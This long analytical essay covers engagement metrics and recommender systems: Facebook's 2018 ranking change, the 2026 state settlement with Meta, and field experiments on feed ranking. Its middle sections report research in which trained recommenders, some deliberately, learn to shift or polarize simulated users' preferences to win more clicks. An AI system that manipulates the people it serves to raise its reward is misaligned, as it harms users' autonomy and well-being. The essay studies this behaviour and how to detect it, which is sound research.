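### Facebook's change of target in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's product teams would focus on helping users have "more meaningful social interactions" rather than on relevant content (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, the head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranking would prioritize posts that spark conversations. Because space in the feed was limited, he wrote, showing more posts from friends and family would mean showing fewer from publishers (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2018).

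Zuckerberg said research had found that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The company also had a motive it publicized less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. At that point the company could act on both motives, and an employee in an internal training video mentioned both an ethical duty to users and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

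Facebook measured success by giving points to different kinds of interaction. A like earned one point, a reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But comments were falling more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. However, in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. Stray and colleagues described the new metric as an explicit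 proxy for well-being, and noted in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing on whether well-being had improved.

People outside the company complained too. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

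Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own explanations, and a party that wants to attack its opponents has good reason to blame an algorithm. Still, parties in several countries gave the same account, and Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

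The model explains part of this. Facebook's target omitted accuracy and civility, and posts that attracted comments and reshares took up space that other posts might have had. But in the model the machine measures the attributes in its target correctly, whereas Facebook's formula mismeasured the one good thing it was supposed to promote, because it could count a quarrel as a meaningful interaction. The model also has no publishers or parties, and much of the trouble at Facebook came from people who changed what they posted to suit the ranking. Adding attributes to the target would have helped with the omissions but not with the other two problems.

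### Which repairs Facebook made and refused

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", after the initials of the new metric. This part boosted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing the boost for posts about civic matters and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

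Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the repair to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Nearly 18 months later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures now outweighed the benefits.

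Zuckerberg's answer in 2020 is the best evidence in this episode that Facebook knowingly kept a harmful target. Staff had been warning about the metric for at least a year, and the company had already applied a fix to part of the feed. He may have valued engagement more than the quality of what people saw, or he may still have believed that the metric measured something good for users and that any fall in it would be a loss for them. Either would explain his decision. The 2018 user surveys gave Facebook a reason to doubt the metric, but Stepanov's memo, as Hagey and Horwitz quote it, does not show what Zuckerberg believed.

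When people use a metric to judge changes to that same metric, a mistake in it can persist indefinitely, even if everyone is honest. In the two-attribute example, suppose the designer accepts a new target only if engagement does not fall. At (10, 0), every move towards the best split lowers engagement, so the designer rejects them all and concludes each time that the change would have hurt users.

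Facebook's later decision to weaken the model that demoted posts "bad for the world" is harder to excuse as ignorance, because users had told the company directly which posts those were. The managers may have thought that keeping up visits justified showing more of these posts, since a feed does no good if nobody opens it, but they must have known about the harm.

Facebook did adopt the repair where staff considered false content most dangerous, and in 2020 it cut the weight of reshares, so the documents are not simply a record of refusal. Stepanov's memo is also one participant's account of a meeting. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Internal memos about what spreads do not show how much a ranking change altered anyone's politics. Experiments on feed ranking are better evidence of that.

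### The states' case against Meta

The states' lawsuit against Meta concerned a different harm. The states alleged that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. They also said Meta had collected data on children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. They filed the suit in October 2023, and the trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case for a coalition of 29 states.

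The case depended on what Meta knew. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies had found young users encountering harmful experiences far more often than the company acknowledged in public, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He also said that Meta consistently put profit before safety. He said it did so because it earns nothing when people step away from the product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*.

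The states then questioned Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it publicly, but 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document reported by the National Law Review (2026). Mosseri denied that changes by Meta's lawyers to a report on teen safety were a cover-up, and KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) quoted him telling the court that he was not encouraging his team to hide anything.

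If Béjar's testimony about the internal studies is right, Meta knew of harmful experiences and understated them. The figure for "Take a Break" suggests that Meta advertised a remedy that hardly anyone used. Neither point would prove that a particular ranking target caused the harm, or that managers had a better target and turned it down. Proving either claim would require the kind of evidence in Stepanov's memo about the News Feed, which includes a proposed change, a test result and a decision.

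The jury never gave a verdict, because Meta and the states announced a settlement on 26 August, in the second week of the trial. The settlement also meant that Zuckerberg would not testify. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, though some reports that day described it as awaiting the court's approval. *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she first pressed the lawyers on the details.

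She signed a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed. It makes the promises enforceable without deciding whether the allegations were true. In it, Meta denies the allegations and all liability, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which is based on the court file. The agreement also states that it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Claims by private individuals and school districts continue, so other courts may still make findings on some of the same facts.

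Meta had reasons to settle whether or not it was guilty. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts called that figure unlikely, if not impossible. The privacy group EPIC noted that a related case in New Mexico had ended earlier that month in a judgment of nearly $1 billion against the company. PPC Land added up the payment schedules and found that the settlement costs Meta at most about $17.2 billion over ten years, of which about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. Meta announced a total of about $18 billion, which the schedules do not support. Even the maximum averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue for each year of payments, so the size of the settlement is little indication of how strong the evidence was.

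The changes to the apps apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the court file describe these main terms:

| Feature | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A default limit of two hours across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift |
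| Night | A default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Likes | Numbers of likes and reactions hidden by default |
| Filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | The option of a chronological feed of followed accounts and friends |
| Oversight | An independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general |

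Most of these terms limit when and how long teenagers use the apps, or remove features that encourage comparison. None of them sets a new target for the personalized feed, which remains available to teenagers who don't choose the chronological one. If the trouble was that the ranking model was optimized for engagement, the settlement reduces teenagers' exposure to the model but doesn't change its target. That is a sensible compromise for a court, since judges can check a two-hour limit much more easily than whether a formula captures well-being.

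The time limit is itself a measurable rule that a company could game. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. The lawyers who wrote the agreement evidently expected someone to stretch shorter videos to that length, because they excluded compilations and videos padded with silence or a still image from this exemption. They also barred Meta from suggesting long videos or messaging to a teenager who has reached the limit. Meta has four months to offer the chronological feed and six months to make many of the other changes, so the effects on teenagers are still unknown.

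Some terms depend on Meta's competitors. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules, the limit falls to one hour per app and the night block grows by three hours. A further $5 billion depends on the competitors adopting those rules and on the most profitable of them making comparable payments. Meta (2026) argued that its protections would only be truly effective if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, because teenagers restricted by one app move to another. Meta benefits if its competitors face the same restrictions, so its claim alone does not establish this. But if Meta is even partly right, a company might keep a target that it knows to be harmful because, if it changed the target alone, it would lose users and help few of them.

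### What the difference means for AI developers

Most plausibly, the 2018 change began as a badly specified target and Facebook later kept parts of it knowingly. James Barnes, a former employee, recalled that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but that the platform had become too complex for the company to see how the change might backfire. By 2020 Facebook knew a good deal more. The case against Meta does not support the same conclusion about teenagers and addiction, because the settlement leaves the states' allegations unproven.

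AI developers can make the same honest mistake when they train a model on user approval or on the share of tasks it completes. If that is the main danger, technical work should help. Developers could measure more of what they care about, restrict side effects on everything else and revise the target before the system has optimized for it too far. They would also need to slow the optimization enough that they can notice harm. Facebook took about two years after introducing the new metric to make a fix for civic and health posts, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a delay does more harm the faster the machine works.

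Those methods do little about a harmful target that managers knowingly keep. In that case, someone outside the company needs access to its internal results and the power to act on them. The settlement gives Meta's auditor part of that role. It also bans misleading statements about safety features, and the states can now enforce that ban without proving a new consumer protection violation. Rules that apply to every competitor would deal with companies' fear of losing users to each other. A better method of specifying targets would still help, because regulators who force a company to abandon one target have to accept another.

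Developers could make the two failures easier to tell apart by stating before a launch which results would lead them to change the target. At least one result should come from a measure that the system was not trained to raise and that managers do not use to judge growth. If that measure worsened and the company changed the target, an honest mistake would be the better explanation. If the company kept the target, its earlier statement would show that it had known what the result meant.

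## Whether recommender systems learn to change their users

People who say that feeds change their users may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that feeds influence what people do or want. A stronger claim is that companies train feeds in ways that reward this influence. The strongest is that deployed feeds have learned to influence their users because doing so brings more clicks later. Russell makes the strongest claim, arguing that feeds make people more extreme because people with extreme views are more predictable and so click more.

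There is good evidence that recommendations influence people. In laboratory experiments with television programs, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* found that the rating a recommender displays anchors viewers' own preferences. Aridor et al. (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a field experiment on the film site MovieLens and found that recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, by more than drawing their attention to it would explain. The results supported the explanation that people learn something from the recommendation about a film they haven't seen, which is different from a shift in their preferences.

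Evidence of lasting change is weaker. An analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon users, republished by HackerNoon, found that their preferences on the site had become harder to change over time. The researchers warned that sampling bias made it difficult to generalize to all Amazon customers.

### When influence pays

Suppose a feed shows a user one item on each of two visits. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5 each time. The user clicks on item B with probability 0.4 on the first visit, but seeing B shifts the user's tastes and raises that probability to 0.7 on the second. A myopic system, which counts only the current visit, picks A first because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that counts both visits picks B, because showing B twice brings 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 expected clicks and showing A twice brings 1.0.

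But engineers usually discount later clicks, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With two visits, B has the higher total only if 0.4 + 0.7γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ is above 0.5. A system that takes later clicks into account will therefore still choose A if γ is below 0.5.

A myopic system, which maximizes only the probability of the next click, can also end up showing B. If it shows B once, by chance or to learn more about the user, the probability of a click on B rises to 0.7, and B becomes the better choice from then on. The system then gets more clicks because the user has changed, although it didn't show B in order to change them.

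### What three simulations found

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes an incentive that exists from one that a system's training reveals to it. In the example, the incentive to show B exists for any feed that users visit twice, but it is hidden from a myopic system. Krueger and colleagues asked whether an apparently harmless change to the training could reveal the incentive.

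Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. Always cooperating therefore scores higher in the long run, but a program trained only on the current round's score should defect. When the researchers trained such programs individually with a standard algorithm, the programs defected.

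They then added an outer loop, a process that compares several learning programs and selects among them. Their main example was population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, even though each still learned only from the current round. Copies that happened to cooperate in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it kept and duplicated them.

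Myopic training sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a myopic version of Q-learning kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A program that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so it tends to collect the extra point while it is cooperating. Because of this correlation, the algorithm overestimated the immediate benefit of cooperating.

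Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before selection can favor influencing users.

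A possible remedy is to keep moving the competing programs between groups of users, so that no program benefits from the changes it has caused. This largely worked in the game, but not in the news recommender.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a precise test for the behavior Russell describes. The test compares the real system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want later. If the two would recommend different things in at least one situation, the real system is exploiting its influence on users.

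Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning program to make 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Because some research suggests that exposure to opposing views can polarize people, they designed the simulation so that seeing articles from the other side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

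The program learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. For left-wing and right-wing users, it then mostly showed the opposing side's articles in the second quarter, followed by articles the user agreed with. It left the centrist's tastes alone because it had no way to change them. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in its training.

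Polarizing users could increase clicks. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles brings 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. If it took 16 right-wing articles to push the user to the maximum, the feed would get 16 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.75 = 12.1. If it took fewer, the gain would be larger. But a much simpler program that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. The Q-learning program still settled on polarizing users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A system can therefore learn to change its users even when the change brings little extra engagement.

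In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues asked how a company could detect such a strategy in a recommender before releasing it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's tastes and how those tastes change, so the company can simulate how users would change under a new recommender.

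It also needs a standard for deciding which changes are worrying. Carroll and colleagues used the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They scored the items users chose against both, and against the tastes users had at the time. A recommender that gets high engagement by changing people scores well on their current tastes but badly on the other two. In the penalized versions, training rewarded all three scores equally.

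| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement, but it pushed users towards items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, which a company might not accept. The scores in the table assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues estimated these changes from records, their method overrated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender but still ranked it below the penalized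 one.

All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to influence users. The simulations show that training can reward influence and that ordinary algorithms can learn to exert it, but not how easily a feed could change real people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

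### Product testing as an outer loop

Companies also compare versions of a feed and keep the one that gets the most clicks, so repeated A/B testing might affect a feed the way population-based training affected Krueger and colleagues' programs. Suppose one version shows item A to a million users and another shows item B to another million. After one visit, A has 500,000 clicks and B has 400,000. After two visits, A has 1 million in total and B has 1.1 million. If the company decides after the second visit, it keeps B, the version that changes its users, even if both versions are myopic and nobody at the company wanted to change anyone.

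Testing versions of a recommender against each other can favor one that changes its users only if some versions' influence increases clicks more than others'. The test must also last long enough for the increase to appear, and each user must stay in the same group. If the company reassigned users every day, people whom one version had changed would often be in another version's group by the time they clicked more, so the other version would get the credit. Moving programs between groups of users is meant to have the same effect.

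Some live tests run long enough for users' tastes to change, at least if they change quickly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. The test ranked posts partly by whether users would return to them after saving them, and clicks on these return visits rose by 0.95–1.42%. The rise was larger over seven days than within the same day.

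But product testing is a weaker outer loop than population-based training, which copies everything the best programs have learned many times in one training run. A/B tests mostly compare designs and settings that engineers have thought of, and a company can run only a limited number of them. Long tests can also count against influence that users come to resent, as in the Facebook experiment where extra notifications lowered engagement over a year. Product testing can in principle reward preference shifts, but nobody knows whether it does so often enough to matter, and a test that measures only engagement can't show this.

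### What companies have disclosed

By 2018, Facebook was using reinforcement learning to decide which push notifications to send (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018, *Horizon*). The old system calculated a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like a feed's ranking score. Gauci and colleagues thought this missed the long-term effects of sending a notification. In the new system, a neural network estimated the long-term value of sending each notification and of not sending it, and Facebook sent the notification if the difference was large enough. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

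Facebook retrained the model every day on data from people who had been exposed to it. In an A/B test, the model matched the old system at first and soon outperformed it. The company adopted the model for certain types of notification and reported a significant improvement in activity. For people who manage Facebook pages, it used a similar model trained on several weeks of their behavior.

This is clear evidence of long-horizon training, but a system that can only send or withhold a notification has little power to change anyone's politics. It could more plausibly learn to get users into the habit of opening the app, and it would be rewarded for doing so.

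YouTube has also worked on reinforcement learning for recommenders. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues credited work by YouTube, Meta and others with significant gains in real-world performance.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a model to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a video creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20% of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. These gains are small, though the company considers even 0.02% highly significant at its size. Small gains do not rule out that users' preferences shifted, since Kasirzadeh and Evans' program polarized its users while gaining very little extra engagement.

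*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pinterest engineers, is the closest thing to a field test of the training horizon. It compared a reinforcement-learning recommender with one that picked the item with the best immediate prediction. On a video platform, the reinforcement-learning version increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. This large effect shows that accounting for later outcomes can improve a recommender's results.

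This result does not show that the recommender changed what anyone wanted. The recommender looked ahead only to the end of a session. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained it in a simulator that used the old model to predict users' responses and kept the summary of each user's interests fixed throughout the session. Because the simulator tracked the latest items and responses, it could represent someone getting into the mood for a certain kind of video, but not someone coming back the next week with different interests. The recommender's gains may have come simply from avoiding repetition.

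Other engineers pursue long-term goals without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behavior that predicts whether occasional Pinterest users will become regular ones. Saving posts and following long trails of related posts predicted this, but skimming many topics did not. They added rewards for the predictive behavior to the ranking models, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. A model can then make one prediction at a time, as a myopic system does, even though its target favors people coming back.

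Part of the case for these rewards is that people with longer sessions came back sooner, by a median of about 2.2 hours when sessions were split at five minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. Keen users may both stay longer and return sooner whatever the feed shows them.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on longer horizons. It applies a reinforcement-learning algorithm to the step that finds candidate items, and optimizes for the whole session.

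Some deployed recommenders are therefore trained in ways that could reward them for changing their users. But companies publish their results as clicks, watch time and return visits, which could all rise because a feed changed people's tastes, matched their existing tastes better, or made the app more of a habit. The public evidence is consistent with Russell's claim but doesn't establish it.

### How to tell a learned strategy from a side effect

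A feed could push people towards extreme content without gaining anything from changing them. If the earlier example also included an outrageous post, C, that the user would immediately click on with probability 0.6, a myopic system would show C. If C also made the user angrier over time, that would be a side effect, because the system would show C even if the user's tastes never changed. The complaints about Facebook's 2018 metric fit this explanation well, because divisive posts drew comments and reshares as soon as people saw them.

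The two explanations call for different fixes. Making a feed myopic would remove its incentive to show B but leave C at the top. Replacing clicks with a better target would solve the problem with C. It might also solve the problem with B, unless shifts in users' tastes could raise the feed's score on the new target too.

An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning users to four groups for several months. The first group would get a myopic feed. The second would get a feed with the same model and posts, but the model would get credit for clicks over the following weeks. The third would get a feed that also gets credit for later clicks, but engineers would train it in a simulator where recommendations never change people's tastes. This third feed is a practical version of Kasirzadeh and Evans' test, and it would keep the other benefits of looking ahead, such as variety. The fourth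 group would get recommendations meant for somebody else, to show how tastes develop without personalization. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that did this on a real platform by replacing users' preference profiles with randomly selected ones.

At the end, researchers would offer everyone the same menu of posts, regardless of what any feed had learned, and record what they chose. They would need a common menu because a feed can raise engagement by learning more about people without changing them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which a temporary campaign had lasting effects on engagement, apparently because the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign. Researchers would also have to include people who had left the platform, because a feed can seem to make its users more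 extreme when it has only driven the moderates away.

| Explanation | What the long-horizon feed does | Choices from the common menu |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme posts win clicks at once | Shows about as many extreme posts as the myopic feed, from the start | Similar after all three personalized feeds |
| The feed has learned to change users | Gives up clicks early and gains more later | Different after the long-horizon feed than after the other personalized feeds |
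| The feed has learned to match users better | Gains clicks by suiting existing tastes | Similar in all four groups |

More than one explanation could be true. For example, if extreme posts attracted immediate clicks and also changed people, menu choices would differ between the personalized groups and the group with random profiles, but not among the personalized groups.

Large platforms have enough users to test whether recommendations change what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment that varied the kinds of titles people saw, with eight groups of about a million users each. If 10% of people would normally choose an extreme post from a menu, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 14,000 people per group by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a tenth of a point takes about 1.4 million.

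Deliberately testing whether a feed can radicalize people would be hard to justify, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experiments on real users raise ethical questions. Researchers could start by testing whether a feed learns to change people's hobbies. If a feed learned to turn people into keen cooks because keen cooks click more, the mechanism would be real, though its effect on political views would still be unknown. If a feed didn't learn to do this even when rewarded for clicks months after its recommendations, it would be hard to believe that earlier feeds had learned to change users' politics.

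## What experiments show about feed ranking and harm to society

A feed that never learned to change its users might still harm a society by showing millions of people the angry posts that attract immediate clicks. Researchers test for such effects by randomly assigning people to different rankings.

Experiments clearly show that feed ranking changes what people see and how they feel while they read. Its effects on what people believe are small and appear in only some experiments. None of the experiments measures how ranking affects society as a whole.

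Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it.

### What people see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed had the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other had the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order. Political posts from the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. Posts from the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts.

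Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts under any ranking. The comparison with followed accounts showed that the ranking added anger beyond what users had chosen by following those accounts. But the study captured each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison from the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Several hundred users let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

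| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranking more than halved the share of posts from news outlets and gave more space to activists and entertainers. It also favored conservative content, although liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so Musk's politics may not be the explanation.

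Facebook's ranking seems to have reduced the share of content from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

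However, Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency measures may explain much of the reported difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

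By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for about half of the reported difference. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed would contain about 59. If the emergency measures had reduced that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the everyday ranked feed would have contained 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, when the experiment was already almost six weeks old. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the election itself may have changed what people posted. Even so, Bagchi and colleagues' figures reduce the size of the original finding but do not reverse it.

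Their criticism also applies to experiments on other platforms. Researchers can register their plans in advance, but companies do not have to announce when they change a ranking. A company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed. There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures for this reason, and concern about the election could also explain them. Some employees claimed that Meta later withdrew them to help growth.

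Another experiment from the collaboration with Meta removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They also knew less about current events. The result supports Facebook's decision to cut the weight of reshares, if the aim was to limit misinformation, but it shows that the same change can remove useful news.

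Few Facebook and Instagram users saw much content from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure to these sources using data on all active adult users in the United States. The sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

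These figures count only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, says in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this could leave out a great deal. He cites researchers' estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody flagged had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. Other subjects may be different, but "rare" here means that users rarely saw sources already caught more than once.

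### How people feel

Milli and colleagues also asked users how each post made them feel. Posts from Twitter's ranked feed made them 0.27 standard deviations angrier than posts from the chronological feed did, but also 0.12 standard deviations happier. Political posts from the ranked feed left users feeling worse about their political opponents than those from the chronological feed did.

When asked whether they wanted to see more posts like the ones shown, users rated posts from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed. But they rated the ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. This is evidence against the view that feeds merely give people what they already want, though it is not decisive, because someone may enjoy an angry post and be reluctant to admit it in a survey.

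Ranking by what people say they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by what the user said they wanted to see and took the top ten. The new feed was happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of posts without such hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without adding posts from the user's own side. A platform would choose from thousands of posts instead of twenty, so its results could be better or worse.

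*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a broader approach, in which a language model labels the values expressed in posts and the feed is ordered by the values a user selects. In its first study, users could distinguish a feed ordered by a single value from their usual engagement-ranked feed more often than chance. This is evidence that the ordering works and that users notice it, but a recognition test cannot show whether they are better off with it.

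Emotional effects also appear when researchers change a feed that people are using. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile political posts far down some users' feeds and added such posts to others'. Short surveys appeared among the posts.

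Users who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger, by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and less sadness, by almost 4 points. Users who saw more hostile posts reported more of both, by about the same amounts. When the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the previous week, they found no significant difference, so the effect on mood was probably brief.

Longer experiments have not found an effect on general well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in life satisfaction after seven weeks. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months and found no effect on well-being either. Users of the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, which suggests that a feed designed to be better for society may be less pleasant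 to read. The decline came mainly from a version that added news and one that added posts challenging stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

These results are weak evidence about teenagers' mental health, which was at issue in the states' case against Meta. The participants were adults, with an average age of about 50 in Gauthier and colleagues' study. The experiments also changed which posts people saw while they kept using the apps, so they could miss harm from lost sleep or long hours of use.

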